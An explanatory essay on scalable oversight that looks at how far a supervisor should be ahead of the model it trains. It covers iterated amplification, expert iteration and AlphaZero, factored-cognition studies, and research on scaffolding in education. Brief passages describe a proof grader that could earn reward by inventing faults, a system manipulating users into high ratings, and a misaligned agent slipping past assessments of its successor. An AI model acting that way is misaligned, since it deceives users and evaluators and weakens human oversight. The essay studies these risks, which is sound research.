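# Should an AI's supervisor be only slightly ahead of it? Small-gap supervision in scalable oversight

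## What does it mean for supervision to sit just beyond the learner?

Scalable oversight is the AI safety problem of how to train and check AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge by themselves. Most AI systems learn at least partly from feedback, and whoever gives the feedback usually knows the task better than the system does. That advantage shrinks as systems improve. Several proposals for replacing this kind of feedback rely on a supervisor only slightly better than the system being trained, often because researchers build the supervisor from that same system. Some people see this small lead as an aid to learning, some as an unavoidable limit, and some as a safeguard.

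Suppose a language model is asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes. It answers that multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a new prime. The idea is Euclid's and it is nearly right, but 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. A supervisor who knows some number theory changes one sentence to say that the result need not be prime, but it has a prime factor that is not on the list. That factor cannot be on the list because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The corrected proof is just beyond what the model produced. Here the model is the learner, and the supervisor is whatever produces the training signal, whether that is a person, another model, or a person working with models.

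### Forms of feedback, and how models train on them

The supervisor can pass the correction on as a demonstration, a preference or a score. A demonstration is a full answer for the learner to copy, which here is the whole repaired proof. A preference only identifies the better of two answers. A score rates an answer with a number. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or critical gap. The primes proof would probably get 0.5.

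A critique identifies what is wrong and where. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts with doctoral-level training to critique proofs by AI models. The experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction would fix, and suggested corrections. They had to read each proof to the end because the first error is often trivial and a later one fatal.

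Shao and colleagues trained a model to grade proofs and rewarded it with 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is an expert's score and s′ is the grader's. Because this reward depends only on the score, the grader could get the full reward while inventing the faults it listed. The researchers therefore added another grader to check whether the listed faults exist.

How the learner uses the signal depends on the training method. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts those probabilities to make a given answer, such as the repaired proof, more likely. Preference tuning takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does this without first training a separate model to predict which answers people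 prefer.

In reinforcement learning, the learner writes its own attempts, and training makes those that score well more likely. The simplest score is pass or fail, usually decided by comparing the final answer with a known one. This suits arithmetic better than proofs. Shao and colleagues point out that bad reasoning can arrive at a right answer, and that many theorems have no final answer to compare.

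Distillation trains one model to match the outputs of another model or of a larger system. The learner may copy the teacher's written answers or match the teacher's full probability distribution over each token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) covers on-policy distillation, in which the teacher responds to text the learner wrote. In this setup, the teacher can become unreliable when it has to continue from the learner's mistake.

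Researchers often measure how far a teacher's probabilities are from the learner's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over every possible outcome. Suppose that after the words "the result", the learner gives 90% to "is prime" and 10% to "has a prime factor", while the teacher gives each 50%. The divergence of the teacher from the learner is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the teacher instead gives 10% and 90%, it is about 1.76, and if the two agree it is zero. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so the divergence is not quite a distance in the everyday sense. It also doesn't measure whether the teacher is better than the learner, since a teacher that confidently produced nonsense would have a large divergence too.

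### Where human feedback runs out

Every one of these methods needs a source for the signal. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by what that source can be. For some tasks, such as playing Go, a program can apply the rules to determine who won. For others, a person can provide the signal by labeling an image or judging how well a car drove. Tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network are "beyond human scale". One person can neither do them nor take in enough of what an AI did to judge it. Judging an economic policy by its results is possible but very slow. Developers therefore tend to pick a measurable proxy for what they want, such as user satisfaction, and a system that pursues it hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

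A less obvious problem with asking people to judge anyway is that training on their approval tends to remove only the errors they notice. Suppose the reviewers of the proof-writing model reliably notice bad algebra but overlook theorems used outside their conditions. Training gets rid of the bad algebra, but the misused theorems remain, and may become more common if they make a proof look finished, so approval becomes weak evidence that a proof is correct. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI systems do safety research, training them for approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

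Mathematics is a fairly easy case for supervision. Bowkis and colleagues count proving a theorem as a "crisp" task, meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree on it. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, however hard the theorem is. But proofs in ordinary language lack that guarantee. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes using Lean to label each step of these proofs and training other models on the labels. Such models might eventually give feedback on proofs too hard for people to check.

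"Fuzzy" tasks have no clear criteria. Some are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The hard ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues include much of AI safety research among these, such as working out what a set of experiments implies about whether the next model is safe.

In January 2026, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people could still read and understand what models produced, and that many current methods relied on this. He also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after working on them for much of 2025. By December, AI was writing proofs that most of its human readers could not keep up with, and *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) described mathematicians' unease after AI proofs of results such as the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

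Two definitions of scalable oversight are in use, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both. The 2016 definition, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. The 2022 definition, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Hiring more reviewers eases a shortage of attention, but it doesn't help when none of them can follow the proof they are reviewing.

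Ansh's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the usual remedy as strengthening the supervisor until it is again more capable than the learner, and keeping it ahead as the learner improves. No more capable person is available, so the added capability often comes from the learner itself. In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants and use them to evaluate the next AI. In iterated amplification, a person divides a question among copies of the learner and combines their answers, and the learner trains on the result. Weak-to-strong generalization instead leaves the supervisor weak and relies on the learner to do better than the labels it trains on.

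Geoffrey Irving, a long-standing researcher on debate, told 80,000 Hours that the leading AI companies all plan to have models help supervise themselves, and that none of the methods in use is certain to work at scale. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier company using such a protocol in production. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2018 amplification paper, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

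### Which gap is small?

A supervisor built from copies of the learner may never be far ahead of it. But "just beyond the learner" could describe the problem, the answer or the supervisor, so the three meanings need separate names.

Task difficulty is how hard a problem is for the current learner. The usual measure is the pass rate, so a problem that the learner solves in 4 of 16 attempts has a pass rate of 25%. Developers already use pass rates to choose training problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), an account of training Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, starts from 15,879 proof problems, selected partly by earlier pass rates to concentrate on difficult ones. Target quality is how good the answer the learner trains towards is, compared with the learner's own. Supervisor strength is how capable the supervisor is at the task, compared with the learner. All three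 change during training. A problem that was hard last month may now be easy, and a supervisor that was far ahead may have lost much of its lead.

They can also move independently. Suppose that the learner usually gets the primes proof right and has slipped this once.

| What the supervisor does | Task difficulty | Target quality | Supervisor strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number theorist corrects one sentence of the primes proof | Low | Slightly better | Far stronger |
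| The same number theorist proves a theorem that the learner has never managed | High | Far better | Far stronger |
| A second copy of the learner rereads a long, difficult proof and fills in a missing case | High | Slightly better | Equal |
| A second copy of the learner writes up a difficult proof with the textbook solution in front of it | High | Far better | Equal, apart from the textbook |

When the number theorist corrects the primes proof, the gap in ability between supervisor and learner is enormous, but the edit is tiny. The size of the edit still depends somewhat on the gap in ability, since a supervisor no stronger than the learner will rarely produce a far better answer without outside help, such as the textbook.

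KL divergence measures a different kind of gap. The number theorist could replace Euclid's argument with Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof, which uses topology. That proof is no more correct than the repaired version, but the learner would almost never have written it, so as a training target it is much further from the learner's own probabilities.

### Speed, availability and safety

One argument for a small gap is that a learner improves fastest when its training material is slightly beyond it. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) draws on education research, where the zone of proximal development means what a student can do with help but not yet alone. The paper is guided by the idea that learning peaks when the input is just harder than the learner can manage independently. This idea concerns task difficulty, and one could make the same claim about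 target quality or supervisor strength, but each version needs its own test. Each test would train matched learners with a small gap and a large one, keeping the other quantities fixed, and compare them after the same amount of training.

The availability claim is that once the learner has caught up with every existing supervisor, a slightly better signal is the only kind anyone can make. Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification in this spirit, with a person working with copies of the learner being "modestly smarter" than the learner alone. They don't argue that the lead should be small. At the start of training, the learner answers at random and its copies are no help, so the supervisor is in effect an unaided human expert with a very long lead, which they consider acceptable. Supporting the availability claim requires evidence that the combined supervisor beats the learner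 in every round, including the late rounds, when no human expert could do so alone.

The safety claim is that small steps from one AI system to the next are easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan for automating safety research in which each AI agent is only a little more capable than the last, in the hope that each can align its successor. Leike sees a related advantage in gradual progress, because developers can adapt their safeguards as the models change. The speed and availability claims put the supervisor slightly ahead of the learner, whereas in this plan the weaker system assesses its stronger successor. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that small steps are enough, since a convincing but mistaken assessment would let a misaligned agent join the workforce that assesses the next agent.

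Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. If the proof-writing model turned out to learn fastest from theorems it proves half the time, that would not produce a supervisor able to mark its proofs once the theorems are beyond every human mathematician. The resulting model would not be easier to check either, and might be harder to check if new versions arrived faster than reviewers could examine them. A company could also find that very small steps keep every version easy to audit but make learning much slower, and decide that the delay is worth it.

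## How does iterated amplification keep its supervisor a little ahead of the learner?

In iterated amplification, the supervisor is a person working with copies of the learner, so each round of training also strengthens the supervisor. In the next round, the person has more capable copies to call on and can take on harder questions. Christiano and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for tasks where nobody has correct answers to train on, but tested it on tasks where correct answers are easy to compute.

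### The person, the learner and the team

The paper calls the person H and the learner X. Amplify(X) is the team of H and several copies of X. When the team receives a question, H asks X a subquestion, reads the reply, and asks another. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H gives a final answer.

A person could not do this for the millions of examples that training needs. The researchers therefore train another model, H′, to imitate H. It has less to learn than X does, because it only has to choose subquestions and combine the replies. Four processes then run in parallel:

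1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains to produce those final answers directly, without the subquestions in between.

None of the four can finish before the others start, because X's replies change as it improves, and H′ then needs fresh examples of how H responds to them.

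X first learns to copy the answers that H can give without help. H can then use X's answers to help answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn. According to the paper, this keeps Amplify(X) "modestly smarter" than X throughout training.

Suppose H always asks three subquestions and X imitates perfectly. Once X can do what one person does, Amplify(X) is equivalent to a team of four people. Once X has learned to match that team, the next Amplify(X) is equivalent to 13 people, and the one after that to 40. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of this process as an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Reaching that limit exactly would take infinite data and an infinitely large model. X and Amplify(X) would then give the same answers, so the supervisor would no longer be ahead.

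The lead can be small because the team doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues say that if ten copies of the learner working together do 10% better than one copy, their answers are still a useful training signal. The ten copies are only needed during training, and afterwards a single copy can do the improved work. The gains might also compound. If performance is on a scale where improvements multiply, eight rounds of 10% come to a factor of about 2.1.

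That calculation assumes X learns everything the team can do. If X reaches only 90% of the team's performance, it ends the round at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its starting performance. With a 10% lead, X improves only if imitation loses less than about 9% of the team's performance. A larger lead would leave more room for loss.

### Where the lead comes from

One of the paper's test tasks uses permutations. A permutation σ is a rule for rearranging a set of positions, here up to 64 of them, so that σ(x) is where position x goes. Applying the rule k times takes x to σᵏ(x), and X has to find this for values of k from 2 to 63. H can look up a single application of the rule and always gets the right result. For anything longer, H relies on two identities:

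σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find where position 5 ends up after 20 applications, H asks X where position 5 ends up after 10. If X outputs 41, H asks where position 41 ends up after another 10, and X's second output is the final answer. For 21 applications, H looks up one more step at the end.

Powers 2 and 3 need only lookups, so they are depth 1. Powers 4 to 7 depend on X's answers at depth 1, and each further doubling adds a level, up to depth 5 for powers 32 to 63. If X is right 90% of the time at one depth and its errors are independent, both of its answers will be right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Amplify(X) is therefore right about 81% of the time one level deeper, ignoring the rare cases where two errors cancel out. Even if the errors aren't independent, the chance that both answers are right is between 80% and 90%.

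The table follows this rule with invented accuracies for X partway through training. It assumes that H′ imitates H perfectly.

| Depth | Powers | X alone | Amplify(X) | Lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 4–7 | 99% | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 8–15 | 90% | 98% | 8 |
| 4 | 16–31 | 20% | 81% | 61 |
| 5 | 32–63 | 2% | 4% | 2 |

The supervisor's average lead is about 14 points, which fits "modestly smarter", but almost all of it comes from depth 4. X already answers the easier questions reliably, and at depth 5 the supervisor does almost as badly as X. The lead therefore depends on the question, and it is largest on questions just beyond those X can answer reliably. As X improves at depth 4, the large lead moves to depth 5.

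The supervisor could also fall behind the learner. If X found a shortcut and reached 85% at depth 4, training it on answers that are right 81% of the time could make it worse. Christiano and colleagues expect X to find its own methods, since it never has to reproduce the decomposition. Hubinger likewise notes that a model could become stronger than the targets it imitates, for instance by finding a more compact way to do the same thing.

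Errors at shallow depths compound at deeper ones. If X stalled at 90% accuracy at depth 1 and copied its supervisor perfectly at every greater depth, its accuracy at depth 5 would be 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. Starting from 99%, it would be about 85%. In the experiment, the team's accuracy at each depth was slightly below X's accuracy one level shallower, and X stayed below the team it was imitating. Accuracy on squares and cubes quickly approached 100%, so the deeper levels could build on mostly correct answers.

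### What the experiments compared

Besides permutations, the researchers used four algorithmic tasks. X had to evaluate a variable defined in terms of other variables, add up a function's values over all inputs matching a pattern, find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network, and find the label attached to a group of connected points. For each task, they compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning from correct answers.

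Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It used about twice as much computation per question, because each target took 3 to 10 calls to both X and H′. But it needed far fewer calls to H, the decomposition procedure, ranging from 6,000 for the variable task to 24,000 for the shortest-path task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. If an expert had to supply each example by hand, this difference would determine which method was practical.

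Supervised learning from correct answers amounts to having a supervisor that is always right, however far ahead of the learner it is. If a small lead made learning faster, amplification should have been faster than supervised learning in these experiments, but supervised learning was at least as fast. In its post about the work, quoted in *AGISF Week 4*, OpenAI says the goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it. The lead was small because the researchers deliberately withheld the correct answers. The results support the claim that a slightly better signal can be enough when no other is available, but they give no evidence that it is preferable.

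The comparison also provides little evidence about slightly better answers. Each question has one correct answer, so a target can't be a small improvement on a wrong answer. In these tasks, a slightly stronger supervisor is right slightly more often.

Both methods used a curriculum that controlled the size of the problems. The size started at 8 and increased, up to 64, whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its dataset. Half of the training problems were of the current size, and the rest were usually smaller. The paper describes the curriculum as unrelated to amplification, since supervised learning also needed one to finish in a reasonable time. Even a learner trained on perfect answers benefited from starting on easier problems, so the benefit came from the difficulty of the problems rather than from the supervisor.

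X learned stably even though its target kept changing. This may be partly because the researchers built the team from an average of recent versions of X, taken over about 1,000 training batches, instead of from the latest version. Early tests suggested that the averaging made training more stable without noticeably slowing it.

In all of these experiments, H was a hand-written program, not a person, and it could split every question. Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate those messier decompositions. They also expect that H′ would need far more data to do so.

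### Search as the supervisor

Game-playing programs had already used a similar loop. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call theirs expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The learner is a neural network that chooses a move without searching ahead. The supervisor is a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations, focusing on moves that have gone well so far. The network is trained to match the search, and the improved network guides the next search towards promising moves.

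They tested this on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with stones. First, they trained a network to imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network became about as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they used the network to guide the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games, while doubling the plain search's simulations produced a win rate of only 56%. Nearly all of the new lead held by the supervisor, the guided search, therefore came from what the network had learned.

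Anthony and colleagues identify two things that determine the speed of learning. The gap between the network and the improved search limits how much the network can gain in each round, and how closely the network can imitate the search determines how much of that possible gain it achieves. On this account, a wider gap is better as long as the network can still imitate the search, so a small lead slows learning.

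The gap between supervisor and learner can be very wide. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the finished network alone rated 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, it rated 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the network with search. The searches used as the supervisor in training were shorter, so the supervisor's lead was probably smaller, but according to the paper these searches usually chose much stronger moves than the network did. Since Elo measures whole games, the improvement on any single move may have been small, adding up over a couple of hundred moves.

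Amplify(X) was only modestly ahead of X because H had so little help. A search with 1,600 simulations per move improves on the learner far more than a handful of subquestions does. Christiano and colleagues could in principle widen the lead by using more computation, either to have H ask more subquestions or to let the copies of X consult further copies.

Games also provide a score from outside the loop. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied to chess, shogi and Go, produces two outputs for each position: the probabilities p of choosing each move, and an estimate v of the final result. Training minimizes

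l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here π is the search's probabilities for the moves, and z is the actual result of the game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. The middle term rewards the network for imitating its supervisor, and the last discourages large values of the network's parameters θ. The first term ties the network's estimates to results determined by the rules of the game. If the network overrates a type of position, it loses games from those positions and its estimate comes down. After training that began with random play, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program.

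Iterated amplification has a counterpart to AlphaGo Zero's imitation term but none to z, the result of the game. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) compares the two methods. In the comments, Charlie Steiner pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even when both players move at random, so the program always has some information that doesn't depend on its own judgment. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

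A score from outside the loop also lets developers check that the lead is real. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won at least 55% of its games against the previous best, although AlphaZero later dropped this test. Nobody could run such a match between two versions of a model that advises on economic policy. H might believe that the team's answers were better than X's when they were only longer or more confident, and X would then be trained to imitate them. The Go example also leaves out whether a stronger system still has the right aims, because people usually measure a Go program's success on a single axis, as AlexMennen (2018) observed.

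### Can people and models split up real tasks?

Without an external score, iterated amplification works only if H can coordinate copies of X well enough to outperform a single copy. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness could lead to others about particular routes, waiting times and groups of passengers. H would then weigh the answers, which involves value judgments as well as facts, and X would learn those judgments too.

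*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) traces the general idea to Andreas Stuhlmüller's factored cognition hypothesis, that people can divide tasks into small, mostly independent subtasks. These subtasks must be more independent than those in ordinary teamwork. Engineers designing a car know that they are designing a car, but a copy of X might see only one subquestion.

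*AGISF Week 4*, a summary of course material on AI safety, raises several doubts about amplification. One is that some tasks are serial, so one step can't begin until another has finished. This is not much of a problem, because the copies can work one after another. The summary also mentions the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs who chose their moves together with help from stronger players. His win is a good reason to doubt that adding more people can always make up for a difference in skill. But the first rounds of amplification only require the group to do better than one of its own members, and a group could do that and still lose to Kasparov. The match is more relevant to later rounds, when the method is supposed to go far beyond what any individual can do.

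From September to November 2018, *Solving math problems by relay* tested the idea on people. Each participant worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed it to someone who had not seen it. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes received ten pages of notes and spent the whole turn reading them. Progress was easier when an earlier participant had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

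Inefficiency is acceptable in amplification, so it would be more useful to compare the relay with one person who has only ten minutes. If the relay solved problems that no single ten-minute worker could, it would provide a training signal despite the wasted time. The organizer thought little could be concluded either way, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the difficulties.

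Ought (2020), a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, asked people to judge arguments instead of constructing solutions. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the system accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

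Across 49 claims and 2,722 judgments, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when they saw subclaims as well. The direction is encouraging, but the last improvement amounts to only two claims, and Ought says its results don't show whether arguments with and without subclaims differ significantly. Ought also chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after collecting the data, separately for each condition. Under another setting, accuracy with subclaims fell to 55%. At the best setting, 10 of the 11 claims the system accepted were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. A supervisor like this could supply a few fairly reliable examples, but its judgments of the remaining claims would be unreliable.

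The mistakes show what gets lost when people divide up a text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. It seemed plausible because the supporting quotations referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered to fit into a short quotation. Judges also failed to notice missing evidence. Ought suggests smaller steps and larger trees of arguments as a remedy, but if every step must pass, adding steps creates more chances to reject a true claim. If each step of a true claim has an independent 90% chance of passing, four steps will all pass about 66% of the time.

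The research group EleutherAI found a similar pattern when it gave nested arithmetic to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 was right 66% of the time when it wrote out intermediate steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17% and under 2%. Adding blank tokens before the answer, which gave the model more computation but no written steps, didn't help. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but these results show that a supervisor can be ahead of the learner and still be a poor supervisor. At three levels, writing out steps was about ten times as accurate as answering directly, yet five out of six of the resulting answers were wrong. Amplification would try to avoid this by training the model on the one-level problems first, which EleutherAI didn't do.

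GPT-3 scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, even when it was shown worked solutions. EleutherAI suspects this was partly because the solutions left out the insight needed to turn the words into a calculation. If finding the right subquestion is the hard part, the human (H) can't delegate it to a model (X) that lacks the same insight. Hubinger similarly argues that amplification won't solve hard problems if they require flashes of intuition that a tree of people can't reproduce.

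Giving each copy only one subquestion may also help it reason. *Reasoning Shift: How Context Silently Shortens LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models solving a problem in isolation with the same models solving it among irrelevant material. If unrelated text makes a model think less about a problem, a copy that sees only its own subquestion could do better than one that sees the whole task. However, it is hard to know in advance which parts of the task are irrelevant.

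OpenAI tried a more realistic task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), which describes its approach as a version of iterated amplification. A model summarized short passages and then summarized the summaries until it had covered the whole book. People judging the higher-level summaries could read the model's summaries of the parts instead of the full text. *AGISF Week 4* notes that this method may miss the overall plot. A remark in the second chapter might matter only because of the ending, and nothing in the second chapter alone would show a copy summarizing it that the remark should be kept. A person running Amplify(X) could read the ending and then ask about the second chapter again, but the book project's fixed decomposition didn't allow this.

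## What does education research say about help pitched just above a student's level?

In iterated amplification, the supervisor's lead is small because no more capable supervisor is available, whereas a teacher usually knows the whole solution and chooses to reveal only part of it. Education researchers have studied that choice since the 1970s. The popular idea that people learn best from tasks just beyond what they can already do draws heavily on their work and on that of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose writings reached most Western readers in the same decade.

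### What Vygotsky meant by the zone

Vygotsky defined the zone of proximal development as the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with an adult's guidance or with more capable peers. In his example, two ten-year-olds solve problems unaided at the level of a typical eight-year-old. When given leading questions or the first step of a solution, one solves problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other only those for nine-year-olds. The two children would score the same on an ordinary test, even though their zones are four years and one year wide.

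The definition puts an upper limit on what help can achieve. It doesn't imply that the best help is only slightly above the child's level, since a child with a four-year zone might learn more from problems three years ahead than from problems six months ahead. The helper can be an adult or a peer, and the definition doesn't imply that either is better.

Seth Chaiklin (2003), in *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction*, argues that most people who use the term "zone of proximal development" misread it. According to Chaiklin, Vygotsky was interested in the development of the whole child, and the zone consists of the mental functions that are still maturing and that the child will need for the next period of childhood. A child who learns to assemble a particular toy with help may not have developed in this sense. Chaiklin says the common reading instead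 assumes that every skill has a zone, that learning depends on help from someone more competent, and that teaching is easiest or most effective inside the zone.

Vygotsky's writing supports Chaiklin. In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, he writes that development lags behind learning, and that when a child masters the four operations of arithmetic, the changes in the child's thinking have only just begun. So the claim that students learn fastest just above their level can't rest on Vygotsky's authority. It needs experimental evidence, and most of the experiments tested a different idea, called scaffolding.

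### Scaffolding and the two rules

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced scaffolding in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), in which a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a wooden pyramid from 21 blocks. Scaffolding is temporary help that lets a child finish a task that would otherwise be too hard, and the tutor removes it as the child improves. Besides explaining, the tutor keeps the child interested and calms frustration. Wood and his co-authors thought a good tutor needs a theory of both the task and the particular student. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) applies this requirement to teaching AI systems.

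The pyramid suits this kind of study because children of this age can't build it alone but can learn to. It has five square layers, each smaller than the one below, and a single block on top. Each layer is made of four blocks joined by pegs and holes. Any peg fits any hole, so children can put the blocks together incorrectly in many ways. Wood (1986), in *Aspects of teaching and learning*, sorts everything a tutor might do into five levels by how much of the next move the tutor takes over.

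| Level | What the tutor does | What is left to the child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encourages the child to make something | Everything |
| 2 | Tells the child to find four big blocks | Finding them and fitting them together |
| 3 | Points at the right blocks | Fitting them together |
| 4 | Turns two blocks so that the peg faces the hole | Pushing them together |
| 5 | Joins the blocks while the child watches | Nothing |

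In 1975, Wood and David Middleton watched mothers teach their four-year-olds this task. The children who could do most by themselves afterwards tended to have mothers who followed two rules. If the child failed after some help, the mother immediately gave more. If the child succeeded, she gave less the next time. Wood calls this kind of help contingent. For example, if a tutor asks for four big blocks and the child picks up small ones, the tutor points at the big ones. If that works, the tutor goes back to a spoken hint for the next layer.

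These rules keep the child's success rate within a certain range. If the tutor always gives one level more help after a failure and one level less after a success, the help settles around the level where the child succeeds about half the time. If the tutor waits for two successes in a row before reducing help, the child's success rate settles at about 71%, because the chance of two successes in a row is then one half. The rules adjust how hard the next move is for the child, while the tutor's own ability stays the same.

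Wood later thought that the rules left out the hardest decision, which is when to step in. In *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), a lecture he first gave in 2002, he says he no longer believes anyone can specify in advance how long to let a student struggle. When he and Heather Wood built computer tutors, they avoided the problem by letting students decide when to ask for help. But research on help-seeking has found that students who know less are less likely to ask when they are in trouble and less able to use the help they get.

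### Testing the rules

The study of mothers couldn't show that contingent help caused the better results, because a quick and attentive child may be easier to respond to. Wood, Wood and Middleton therefore ran an experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (1978). A trained tutor taught 32 young children to build the pyramid, using a different method for each group of eight. One group got demonstrations, one got only spoken instructions, one got a mixture of demonstrations and vague hints, and one got contingent help. When the children then tried the task alone, those who had received contingent help did far better than the rest.

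The difference was suspiciously large. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* gives effect sizes between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 3.25 means the average child in the contingent group would score higher than more than 999 in every 1,000 children taught another way. Successful tutoring programmes usually produce effects well below one standard deviation. Random assignment doesn't reliably balance groups of eight, so a few unusually keen children in one group could have distorted the result. Even so, nobody repeated the experiment directly for more than 40 years.

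Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, did so with 285 three-year-olds and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They used the same block puzzle and randomly assigned children to the same four methods. When tested alone, children who had received contingent help did no better than the other three groups on outcome, efficiency or independence. Hendrick adds that the statistical analysis gave strong evidence of no difference, rather than just failing to detect one.

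Tutors' mistakes can't explain why the two studies disagree. Tutors followed the rules 68.9% of the time in the replication, compared with 70% in the original according to Smit and colleagues. (Wood's 1986 chapter gives about 85% for the original.) The three non-contingent groups also performed much as they had in 1978. But the eight children in the original contingent group attempted the task far more often than their counterparts in the replication, perhaps because they were more motivated or more confident to begin with.

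Smit suspects inattention was partly responsible, since many of the three-year-olds lost interest and the older ones did much better in pilot tests. Wood told her that young children's surroundings have changed a lot since the 1970s, though he still thought preschoolers could learn the task. Both explanations could be true, but they don't explain why three of the four groups had similar results in both studies.

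Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* quotes Smit as saying that scaffolding works less well than people believed, not that it doesn't work at all. In the experiment, some children saw whole steps demonstrated while others got only as much help as they seemed to need, and the smaller steps showed no advantage. This is fairly direct evidence against a simple rule of small steps, at least for one short session with very young children.

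A larger study in ordinary classrooms also failed to find the expected benefit. *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom* (van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, 2015) studied 30 Dutch teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15 during five lessons on the European Union. Seventeen of the teachers learned to diagnose what a group of students understood before helping. In one exchange, a teacher asks what "internal market" means and a student says it has to do with the market on Sunday. Asking how the term relates to the European Union and trade would count as contingent because the teacher gives more help after a poor answer, while telling the student to carry on working would not.

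The training raised the share of contingent responses from 43% to 87% among the trained teachers, while the share among the others rose only from 42% to 45%. But more contingent help did not lead to larger gains on either achievement test. The only effect appeared on the multiple-choice test, after the researchers had adjusted for how much effort students said they made. Contingent help went with larger gains when groups worked for a long time between visits from the teacher, but less contingent help went with larger gains when visits were frequent.

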